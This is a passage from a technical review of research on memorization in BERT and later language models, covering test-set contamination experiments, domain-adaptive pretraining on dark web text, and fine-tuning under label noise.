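Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that memorization is "an essential key to success for BERT". This conclusion depends on the further assumption that BERT overfits its word-prediction task during pre-training, so that if it can restore a sentence's words, it has already seen at least part of the sentence. They offer no measurement to support this assumption. Amador Díaz López's finding that BERT restored only 61% of masked tokens in Wikipedia passages is evidence against it, since pre-training made about 40 passes over Wikipedia.

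A simpler explanation is that ordinary sentences are easier both to complete and to classify. In a review that reads "The film was a complete waste of time", most of the words are predictable and the sentiment is obvious, whether or not BERT has seen the sentence before. In "Less a thriller than a tax return with gunfire", both the words and the sentiment are harder to guess. A set of reviews with both kinds of sentence would produce a correlation between PreCog and accuracy even if BERT had memorized none of them.

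In CoLA, the grammaticality task, the score may be related to the correct answer, because an ungrammatical sentence often contains a word that BERT rates as unlikely in that position. Ungrammatical sentences are therefore probably more common among the low-scoring ones. If BERT classifies grammatical sentences more accurately than ungrammatical ones, that alone would produce a gap in accuracy between high- and low-scoring sentences.

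QNLI's answer sentences come from Wikipedia, which BERT trained on, so most QNLI examples should score high if PreCog detects exposure. Only 34% score above 80. This is a partial check, because each example also includes a question that people wrote for the dataset, but it suggests that the score varies for reasons other than whether BERT has seen the text.

The group also tested a version of BERT with extra training on text from the target domain. It was more accurate on seven of the eight tasks and slightly less accurate on SST-2. In MRPC, the paraphrase task, most of the improvement came from low-scoring examples, whose accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.854. Accuracy on high-scoring examples rose only from 0.867 to 0.880. This pattern would be expected if the extra training supplied knowledge that BERT lacked. In CoLA, however, high-scoring sentences gained 2.1 points and the rest gained 0.8,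 so the extra training did not consistently help with sentences that were unfamiliar to BERT.

Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the GLUE examples appear in BERT's training corpus. Doing so would at least separate the sentences BERT was trained on from those it was not. A stronger test would measure counterfactual memorization by comparing BERT with a copy that was never trained on those sentences. Without either check, the GLUE results show that BERT classifies predictable sentences somewhat better, but not why.

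### BERT on dark web text

Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of the Language*, looked on the dark web for text that BERT could not have memorized. The dark web consists of sites that search engines do not index and that people can reach only with special software such as Tor. BERT was originally trained on books and Wikipedia, so sentences from these sites should be new to it. If BERT's success depends on having seen many of the sentences people write, it should lose its advantage on these sentences.

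The researchers built four classification tests from sets of 571 texts each. They randomly split the texts into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this five times. In the hardest test, the model trained on texts about drugs and then classified forum posts. The other models included networks that work from individual words or from syntax, the grammatical structure of sentences. An earlier version of *The Dark Side of the Language* (2022) reported that these networks "largely outperform" pre-trained models such as BERT.

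The study also gave BERT additional masked-word training on the dark web texts before fine-tuning. One version trained only on the training texts, and another on all the texts, including the test sentences but not their labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the tests ordered by how well ordinary fine-tuned BERT did.

| Additional masked-word training | Test A | Test B | Test C | Drugs to forums |
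|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 84.4 | 65.2 | 50.7 |
| Training texts only | 95.4 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 51.7 |
| All texts, including test sentences | 97.4 | 89.7 | 72.4 | 55.6 |

Training on all the texts raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers infer that huge pre-training collections may help these models because they contain many of the sentences the models later process. The version trained only on the training texts is the better comparison, though, because it had learned dark web language without seeing the test sentences. Adding the test sentences raised its accuracy by 2.0 points in test A, 5.9 in test B, 1.4 in test C and 3.9 in the drugs-to-forums test.

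The size of the test sets gives a rough idea of how much of this could be chance. If each test compares two sets of 571 texts, each split has about 343 test texts, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points in test A, 2.6 in test B, 3.4 in test C and 3.8 in the drugs-to-forums test. Testing both models on the same texts and averaging over five splits should reduce these errors, but by an unknown amount, because the splits reuse the same texts. The 5.9-point gain in test B is probably real, but the 1.4-point gain in test C could easily be noise.

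In test C, BERT gained nearly 6 of its 7 points from training on the training texts alone, before it had seen any test sentences. In the drugs-to-forums test, BERT stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes, even after training on the posts it had to classify. KERMIT, a network that uses the grammatical structure of sentences, did better, at 58.4%. Seeing the test sentences apparently did little to help BERT when the labelled examples came from a different kind of text.

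In the additional training, the version that used all the texts saw the test sentences, but it also saw about 43% more dark web text than the version that used only the training texts. A fair test of exposure would give both versions the same amount of text.

### Exposure to the test sentences or to similar text

*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) ran that comparison on 25 text classification tasks. One copy of BERT received extra masked-word training on the unlabelled test texts, another received it on an equal number of different texts from the same dataset, and a third received none. Dubey then fine-tuned all three on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and compared their accuracy on the same test texts. The number of unlabelled texts ranged from 50 to 500, and Dubey repeated the procedure on 20 to 100 random samples per task.

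Extra training on different texts of the same kind as the test texts raised BERT's average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the amount of data. Using the test texts instead changed the average by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. GPT-2 gave similar results. Averaged over both models and all settings, the difference was less than 1 point on every task. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from training on the same kind of text, with no measurable gain from seeing the test sentences themselves.

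Dubey also checked whether one pass over the texts was not enough for memorization to matter. After a second pass, GPT-2's loss on those texts was 20% lower, but its classification accuracy fell equally whether it had trained on the test texts or on different ones.

In another experiment, Dubey trained Mistral 7B, a larger autoregressive model, on unlabelled test prompts from a news classification task, and then applied a published statistical test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark. The test flagged this model (p = 0.015) but not a copy trained on different texts from the same task (p = 0.33). The flagged model showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy, so a model can evidently retain a trace of its test texts without classifying them better.

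These results make exposure a less likely explanation for the dark web gains, but do not rule it out. Dubey's experiments were larger and better controlled, but *The Dark Side of the Language* may have involved more passes over the text, which would strengthen memorization. Random variation could also explain the gains. When Dubey reanalysed one setting using a single random sample per task, as many benchmarks do, there was a 47% chance of finding an apparently significant effect in either direction. That analysis used 25 comparisons, and the dark web study has 20, from four tests with five splits each. However, the dark web models had more labelled examples, which should make their results more stable. Dubey added the test texts after the original pre-training, so the findings may not apply to test texts that a model sees during pre-training. Experiments with planted examples test that case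 directly.

### Learning the language of a domain

Earlier work had shown that further training on similar text can improve a model substantially. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained with the same masked-word objective on 160 gigabytes of text. They continued its training on one of four domains (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews), then fine-tuned it on two tasks from that domain. They reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

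The improvement was largest where the domain differed most from RoBERTa's original training text. On ACL-ARC, in which the model identifies why one scientific paper cites another, further training on computer science papers raised the score from 63.0 to 75.4. RoBERTa's original training text already included a lot of news, and further training on news left its score unchanged at 93.9 on AGNews, in which it sorts news articles by topic.

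Further training on text from an unrelated domain usually made the model worse. On a task about politically biased news, further training on computer science papers lowered the score from 86.6 to 76.4, while further training on news raised it to 88.2. The improvement therefore depended on the text resembling the task, not just on more training.

Much of what the model learned also applied to documents it had not seen. Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on biomedical papers, then measured its average loss on hidden words in biomedical papers they had kept out of the training. The loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99. When they did the same with computer science papers, it fell from 1.63 to 1.34. Memorizing particular papers would not produce these improvements.

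The classification results alone cannot rule out exposure to the test texts. The computer science collection contained 2.2 million full papers, which may have included some of the papers in the ACL-ARC test set. A second experiment avoided this problem by training RoBERTa only on the unlabelled training texts of each task, for 100 passes. This improved the score on all eight tasks, for example from 63.0 to 67.4 on ACL-ARC and from 86.6 to 90.4 on the politically biased news.

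The benefit was often specific to one dataset. Further training on the texts of one biomedical task lowered the score on another biomedical task from 81.9 to 80.4. More text from the task's own dataset did help. Gururangan and colleagues used 500 labelled examples for a task of labelling sentences in medical abstracts. Further training on those 500 texts gave a score of 79.8, and adding the rest of the unlabelled training set, some 180,000 texts, raised it to 83.4. The additional text in the dark web study could have helped in the same way, though the increase there was far smaller.

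Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DarkBERT*, applied this approach to the dark web on a larger scale. They collected 6.1 million pages, filtered them to 5.8 gigabytes of text, and continued training RoBERTa on that text for about 15 days. On CoDA, a set of 8,855 dark web pages in ten categories such as drugs and hacking, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 93.3 and DarkBERT had 94.3. On DUTA, an older and noisier set, RoBERTa had 78.6 and DarkBERT had 80.0.

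Ordinary BERT scored 92.1 on CoDA without any pretraining on dark web text, so unseen sentences were evidently not a great obstacle when it had thousands of labelled pages to learn from. It had only about 800 in the tests in *The Dark Side of the Language*, and a shortage of labelled examples may explain some of its poor results there.

DarkBERT's advantage was larger on specialized tasks. It scored 80.0 at detecting sites where criminals publish stolen data, compared with 72.8 for the best version of BERT, and 52.9 against 28.5 at identifying important threads on hacking forums. RoBERTa did worse than BERT on both tasks, scoring 36.3 and 21.4, even though it was slightly better on CoDA. The datasets were small, with only 105 positive examples in the first, so RoBERTa's fine-tuning may have gone badly, which makes BERT the safer baseline for judging DarkBERT.

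Examples suggest that DarkBERT learned the vocabulary of the dark web. When Jin and colleagues hid "MDMA" in the title of an advertisement for a "Dutch MDMA" pill, DarkBERT's guesses for the missing word included "pills", "oxy" and "champagne", a name that dark web sellers use for a drug. A version of BERT trained on a Reddit drug forum guessed "singer", "sculptor" and "driver", because a word for a profession often follows "Dutch" on the ordinary web. DarkBERT also correctly classified pages that the other models got wrong, and many of these pages contained dark web jargon. DarkBERT could have learned these terms from other pages, so it would not need to have memorized the pages it classified.

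Even so, some test pages may have been in DarkBERT's training text. Jin and colleagues describe removing duplicate pages from their collection, but not removing pages that also appear in CoDA or DUTA. The gain on CoDA is only 1 point, and it may reflect both vocabulary and exposure to test pages.

Jin and colleagues also trained two versions of the model, one on the raw text and the other on text from which they had removed email addresses, web addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. The two versions scored 94.25 and 94.29 on CoDA, and 80.01 and 79.98 on DUTA. Training on private identifiers brought no benefit in page classification. But they also masked identifiers in the test pages, so the comparison does not show whether remembering identifiers would help the model classify pages that contain them.

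### Familiar facts and invented ones in recent models

PreCog compares different sentences, which can vary in difficulty as well as familiarity. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, avoided this problem by comparing familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers with invented ones, but kept the wording and the required reasoning the same. Each article had ten invented versions, which gave 12,000 questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

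One invented article describes the liberation of a country called Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the text contains everything needed for the answer, 11. The models were instructed to use only the supplied document, so knowledge of the original country should not have mattered.

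Tighidet and colleagues tested nine autoregressive models, and all were less accurate on the invented versions. Across all questions, accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented details, the models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for every model.

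One possible cause is that the models ignore the document and recall the answer from the original article. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the models' wrong answers matched the original ones. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2% did. Keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates, which should make the stored facts easier to recall, produced similar rates of 2.0 to 3.2% in the four models tested. Simple recall of stored answers therefore explains few of the errors.

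Stored facts may still interfere when a text mixes real and invented details. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, six of the seven models they tested did worst with between 50 and 80% replaced, and slightly better with all of them replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. A text that mixes real names with false facts may conflict with what a model has learned, whereas a wholly invented text does not. However, the improvements were all smaller than 1 percentage point and may be due to chance.

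Invented names could also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to remembered facts. A name such as "Velanthor" may break into unusual word pieces, and a model has no associations to help it track who or what the name refers to. Unfamiliar names cannot be the whole explanation, because changing only the numbers and dates lowered one model's accuracy by 4.5 points on questions whose correct answers stayed the same. Another model lost 3.8 points when only the names changed.

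*MemoReason* gives better evidence than PreCog that familiarity affects performance, because its familiar and unfamiliar texts match in structure. It does not measure the benefit of having seen a particular sentence, and its models answer questions about a supplied document, whereas BERT learns each task through fine-tuning. Tighidet and colleagues looked for a link to exposure in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often the names in each article appeared in that text and compared the counts with the drop in accuracy when invented names and figures replaced the real ones. The correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, so more frequent names did not go with a larger drop. But all the articles covered well-known subjects, and including obscure ones might change the result.

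## Controlled experiments: planting test examples in the pre-training text

Observational measures such as PreCog cannot establish which sentences a model saw in pre-training. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by planting the sentences themselves. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) added test examples to BERT's pre-training text with the correct labels beside them, then measured how much this helped after fine-tuning. The presence of test material in a training corpus is usually called contamination.

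### Memorization and exploitation in BERT

The main task was SST-5, in which a model rates the sentiment of a sentence from a film review on a five-point scale. Magar and Schwartz drew 1,000 training examples and two test sets of 1,000 examples each. They mixed the training examples and one test set (the *seen* set) into text from Wikipedia, and left out the other test set (the *unseen* set). Each label followed its sentence, as in "I love it! 1". They pre-trained BERT from scratch on this mixture, fine-tuned it on the same training examples, and tested it on both test sets. They assigned examples to the two test sets at random, so a large difference in accuracy between the sets must come from the planting.

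They calculated this difference twice:

$$\mathrm{mem} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}}(\text{seen}) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}}(\text{unseen}), \qquad \mathrm{expl} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}(\text{seen}) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}(\text{unseen}).$$

The first measure, *memorization*, uses the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. The model receives the sentence followed by a mask, and its answer is the most probable of the possible labels. The second measure, *exploitation*, uses the fine-tuned classifier, which receives the sentence without a mask.

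In a hypothetical example, the pre-trained model fills in the right label for 45% of the seen sentences and 25% of the unseen ones, so memorization is 20 percentage points. The fine-tuned classifier gets 38% of the seen sentences and 35% of the unseen ones right, so exploitation is 3 points. The model has stored many labels, but they add little to its test score.

With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of each planted example, memorization reached about 60 points and exploitation almost 40. Both increased with the number of copies. BERT's training hides only 15% of tokens, so with 200 copies the model has to predict each label about 30 times. When Magar and Schwartz kept 100 copies and hid the labels more often, both measures rose, which suggests that they depend on how often the model has to predict the label as well as on the label's presence in the text.

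Repeated passes over the corpus have much the same effect as extra copies. In a separate test, Magar and Schwartz continued training Google's BERT on Wikipedia text with planted examples. Ten copies gave 2.1 points of exploitation after one pass and 6.9 after five, close to the 7.7 points from 50 copies in a single pass. BERT's original training made about 40 passes, so it would have shown the model a labelled example about 40 times even if the corpus contained only one copy.

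Adding more ordinary text weakened the effect. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, the smaller BERT still had 15 points of memorization on SST-5, but less than 1 point of exploitation. Magar and Schwartz found similar trends on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Memorization of 10 points or less never led to exploitation, and higher memorization only sometimes did.

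The larger BERT memorized more than the smaller one in almost every comparison, but it showed no exploitation until the corpus reached 300 million tokens, after which exploitation grew to between 2 and 4 points. In the smaller model, exploitation was 2 to 6 points when there was little Wikipedia text and shrank as the corpus grew.

Timing changed the results even more. When Magar and Schwartz planted all the examples in the first third of pre-training, exploitation reached 17 points, more than memorization. Planting them in the middle third gave the most memorization. Planting them in the last third gave no exploitation, although memorization stayed fairly high. Part of the reason is that BERT's usual schedule lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, towards zero by the end. With a constant learning rate, late planting produced more memorization and more exploitation.

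Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, has a related effect because one example has more influence on the update in a small batch. At a batch size of 2, memorization reached 49 points and exploitation 14, and both fell as batches grew.

### Why the two measures come apart

Models did not always exploit the labels they had memorized, because fine-tuning changes how a model produces its answer. The memorization test puts a mask where the label appeared in training and uses the layer that predicts words. The fine-tuned classifier uses a new output layer, so a memorized label helps only if fine-tuning connects it to that layer.

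Fine-tuning may not make this connection. A model can fit the 1,000 training examples by learning to recognize sentiment or by retrieving their labels from memory, since the pre-training text contained those labels too. Learning to recognize sentiment helps equally with seen and unseen test sentences, while retrieval helps only with the seen ones. Magar and Schwartz did not test this mechanism directly, but their results across random seeds, which vary the random choices in fine-tuning, are consistent with it. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three with the lowest accuracy on unseen examples.

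Exploitation could exceed measured memorization because the memorization test prompts the model for the label in only one way, so it gives a lower limit on what the model has stored. After early planting, the model trained on much more ordinary Wikipedia text, in which a rating rarely follows a sentence. This may have made the model less likely to predict the label at the mask while leaving a trace elsewhere in the network that fine-tuning could still use. Magar and Schwartz call such traces "implicit" memories.

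The larger BERT's difference of 2 to 4 points is only weak evidence of exploitation, because with 1,000 examples in each set, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points. Magar and Schwartz averaged over ten fine-tuning runs, which reduces the effect of variation between seeds but not the chance that one test set is slightly easier.

The models were also much weaker than the real BERT. Their accuracy on unseen SST-5 examples was 33 to 37%, compared with 45% for Google's smaller BERT after the same fine-tuning. A model that is poor at recognizing sentiment may gain more from memorized labels. The test examples were also repeated heavily. One hundred copies of 2,000 examples make 200,000 planted lines, which would be about 6% of the smallest corpus at 20 tokens per line. Every planted sentence also had its label beside it. Dubey planted test texts without labels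 and found no measurable benefit, so these results are not evidence that seeing a sentence without its label helps.

### Planted answers in autoregressive models

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared planting the test inputs alone with planting the inputs, prompts and answers. They pre-trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens and tested it by prompting, without fine-tuning. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the F1 score rose from 9.1 to 9.8 with the inputs alone and to 11.5 with the prompts and answers as well. On news summaries, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary rose from 24.8 to 26.8 and 28.8, respectively.

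On SST-2 the order was reversed, with accuracies of 48.3% for the clean model, 54.9% with inputs alone and 51.0% with answers. But a model that always answered "positive" would have scored 55.8% on these examples, so the differences may reflect a shift towards the more common label. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, all three versions scored about 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Jiang and colleagues also found that scores often rose as the number of copies increased to about ten and then declined, though not on every measure. This pattern is hard to interpret for the two tasks where the model performed no better than chance.

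*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect for translation, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Planting sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. This was 2.5 times the increase in the smaller model. Planting only the originals or only the translations generally had smaller and less consistent effects.

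Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of repetition more precisely. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training text and held out 10,000 others. They also removed near-duplicates, because some benchmark questions reveal the answers to others. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

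| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. Accuracy rose steadily with repetition, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The larger models gained more from 4 or 12 copies even though they trained on proportionally more text.

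### How planted examples fade

The table covers models trained on relatively little text for their size. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer had a detectable effect. In another run, they planted 144 copies within a short stretch near the start of training. The advantage was large at first but disappeared after about 12 billion tokens of new text.

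One cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Each step multiplies what is left of an earlier update by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. If $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$ and $\lambda$ is the decay strength, the share of an update from step $a$ that directly remains in the weights at a later step $b$ is

$$s(a,b) = (1 - \lambda\eta_{a+1})(1 - \lambda\eta_{a+2})\cdots(1 - \lambda\eta_{b}).$$

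With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay strength of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of earlier updates, so only about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this calculation predicts, and some occurred even without weight decay. Using published training settings and an assumed decay strength, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This estimate is rough because early examples also influence the direction of all later training.

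The model forgot the planted examples completely only when it trained on new text. When it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the planted examples kept part of their advantage. BERT's training was closer to this second case, because it made repeated passes over its text and would have seen any labelled test example again on each pass. The effect of planted examples may therefore last longer in BERT than in recent models trained on most of their text only once, though no one has run this comparison with masked models.

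### Traces that return after further training

A model can retain some trace of planted test questions even after it stops scoring higher on them. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pre-training of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In the first 2 billion tokens, they placed five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming tasks). Scores on the planted tests jumped at first, but by the end of pre-training the models scored about the same as copies trained without the planted tests.

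Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' separate training sets. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly all cases and reached 4 in one. This happened with both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives rewards for correct ones. Similarly, when test examples were planted early in BERT's pre-training, fine-tuning revealed more than the memorization test had detected.

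The gaps are small relative to the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy of 60% the margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is nearly 4 points. This calculation treats the scores as independent, which probably overstates the margin because both models answer the same problems. It also leaves out variation between training runs. The agreement across models and tasks is therefore stronger evidence than any single gap.

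After fine-tuning, the models with planted examples did better only on the planted tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related tests that had not been planted. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that this came from the quality of the planted text and its use of the exact test prompt.

Fine-tuning can also erase planted answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pre-trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They then fine-tuned the models on separate MATH training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions when the pre-training text had included fewer than 10 copies, but raised it when there had been more than 10. On altered problems, fine-tuning usually lowered the loss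 even in the models with planted examples, so they apparently learned something general about mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorized.

Models also needed more repetition to write out a long solution than to choose between a few answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the share of problems solved barely improved with up to 10 copies of the test set, then jumped at around 100. At that level, the test set made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, however many copies of the originals they had seen.

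### Planted examples at realistic scale

Planted answers can still raise scores in models with billions of parameters. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training text of an unfinished version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After they continued training for 13% of the remaining schedule, 87% of the gain disappeared. Two benchmarks showed no significant remaining effect, and the other two kept about 2 points. A leak halfway through training may therefore matter little by the end, but the same leak shortly before release could seriously distort a score.

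The most extensive experiment uses *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a suite of open autoregressive models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained matching versions with and without planted text on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They planted test questions, book passages and biographies, randomly assigning each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. Planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

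In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks, which test factual questions, everyday physics and the choice of a plausible continuation. With 500 billion tokens, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. Even the larger corpus is small by commercial standards, since Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. The effect of a single copy in a corpus of that size is untested, but it would probably be weaker, based on the trend from 100 to 500 billion tokens.

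Wei and colleagues also varied when the text was planted during the training of models with 1 billion parameters. Text planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the final model, while text planted only in the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout. With BERT, early planting led to the most exploitation. The two results may not conflict, because the Hubble tests used the models without fine-tuning and so are closer to Magar and Schwartz's memorization measure than to their exploitation measure. Fine-tuning might still have revealed traces of the early text.

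The benefit was mostly limited to the planted questions. Models trained on planted examples generally did no better on other questions from the same benchmark, apart from small gains on the factual questions and in some versions of the continuation task. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, they did worse on unseen questions. Changing the format could also reverse the benefit. When the researchers planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences with a gap, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

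The biographies show that the same training can affect test scores and privacy differently. Each described a fictional person, with details such as a birthplace, university and email address. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse with only a name. Wei and colleagues then trained models on varied paraphrases instead of exact copies. Paraphrased MMLU questions did not help the model answer the originals, but paraphrased biographies still exposed personal details. At high repetition, the larger model revealed more from a name alone than it had after training on exact copies.

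## Fine-tuning experiments: noisy labels, rare classes and removed examples

Label memorization is easier to test in fine-tuning, where every example already has a label, than in the planting experiments, where researchers had to add labels to BERT's pre-training text. Researchers can make some labels wrong and record when the model starts to reproduce them, or cut a class down to a few examples. They can also remove the examples that the model memorizes most and measure how much accuracy it loses.

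### Three phases of fine-tuning with wrong labels

Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to mark each word in a text as part of the name of a person, a place, an organization or something else, or as not part of a name. Their main dataset was CoNLL03, a collection of news reports. They randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels, so that "Pakistan" might be labeled as a person, and measured performance on clean validation data. Since nothing in the text supports a random label, a model can fit it only by memorizing it.

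Training went through three phases. During *fitting*, F1 scores on the training and validation data rose quickly as BERT learned general patterns. During *settling*, both scores stayed almost level for several passes over the data. BERT gave most of the mislabelled words their correct labels, so it matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would. This phase was shorter when more labels were wrong. During *memorization*, BERT gradually fitted the wrong labels, and its validation score fell.

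With 30% noise, stopping in the settling phase lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. The exact stopping point hardly mattered because the score stayed level for a long time. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, went through the same phases, and RoBERTa was the most resistant to noise.

During settling, mislabelled examples have a much higher loss than correctly labelled ones, and Tänzer and colleagues used this difference to detect them. They fine-tuned BERT for four passes over the training data, then chose the loss threshold that best split the examples into two groups. With 10% noise, 92% of the examples above the threshold were mislabelled, and these included 96% of all mislabelled examples.

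The method depends on comparing the model's predictions with the labels early in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs, 39.4% of which had wrong labels. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the model had memorized nearly all the wrong labels.

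Tolerance of random noise also depends on the number of classes. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) made 70% of the labels wrong in AG-News, a dataset with four news topics, and BERT's test accuracy fell by only about 10%. Each article had a 30% chance of carrying the right label and about a 23% chance of carrying each wrong one. The right label was therefore still the most common one among articles on each topic, so a model that learns the most common label will usually be correct.

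Models tolerate less label noise when there are only two classes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped some of the labels on positive and negative reviews and fine-tuned autoregressive models on them. With 20% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 and Qwen2 both scored 90.7% on sentiment. With 40% flipped, GPT-2 fell to 75.5% and Qwen2 to 57.7%. Individual results were erratic, however, and Llama-2 scored higher with 30% flipped than with 20%.

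### Pre-training and forgetting

Tänzer and colleagues attribute the settling phase to pre-training. When they trained the same network from random starting weights, it scored lower and began fitting the wrong labels without a settling phase. A pre-trained image network showed no clear settling phase either, so pre-training alone does not guarantee one.

Pre-training isn't always necessary either. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small autoregressive models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum for almost all the examples with wrong answers, although it had never seen those correct sums. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. Addition follows a simple rule that a small network can learn before it memorizes exceptions.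 There is no such rule for finding names, and pre-training may help by giving BERT the general patterns in advance.

Pre-training also makes BERT less likely to forget what it learns during fine-tuning. Tänzer and colleagues counted *forgetting events*, in which a model classifies a training example correctly after one pass and incorrectly after the next. The table gives the share of learned examples that each model forgot at least once. JNLPBA is a set of biomedical texts, and a bi-LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions.

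| Model | CoNLL03 | JNLPBA |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 78.2% | 98.8% |
| BERT without pre-training | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| Pre-trained BERT | 3.0% | 16.9% |

Most of the difference in forgetting between the bi-LSTM and pre-trained BERT remains when BERT has no pre-training, so it must come from the design and size of the networks or from how they were trained. Pre-training reduced BERT's forgetting by a further 70% on CoNLL03 and 35% on JNLPBA. But a low rate of forgetting does not show that BERT memorized the examples, because BERT will also keep getting an example right if it has learned a general pattern that covers it.

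The examples that BERT forgot most often were unusual. In one run of 50 passes, it forgot the label of one word 11 times. The word was "The", marked as part of a place name in a cricket report on a match "between England and Pakistan at The". The label is probably right, because the next word is probably "Oval", the name of a London cricket ground, although Tänzer and colleagues treat the label as a mismatch. If it is right, BERT was rejecting a valid rare case as if it were noise.

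### Real annotation errors

Unlike the errors produced by random permutation, which few annotators would make, real errors tend to follow patterns, and BERT is much less robust to them. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that a program had labelled with simple rules, such as labelling a headline "Africa" if it named an African country or its capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and training on them lowered accuracy by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels. The size of the Hausa dataset may explain part of the drop, since it had only about 2,000 training headlines, compared with 108,000 articles in AG-News.

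*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) removed that difficulty by comparing several sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL03. One set was carefully corrected. The others contained errors by experts, crowd workers, automatic methods that used name lists or rules, and GPT-3.5. For each set with real errors, the researchers simulated two more with similar amounts of noise. One matched the real set's rate of confusion between each pair of classes but placed the errors at random. The other used uniform noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely.

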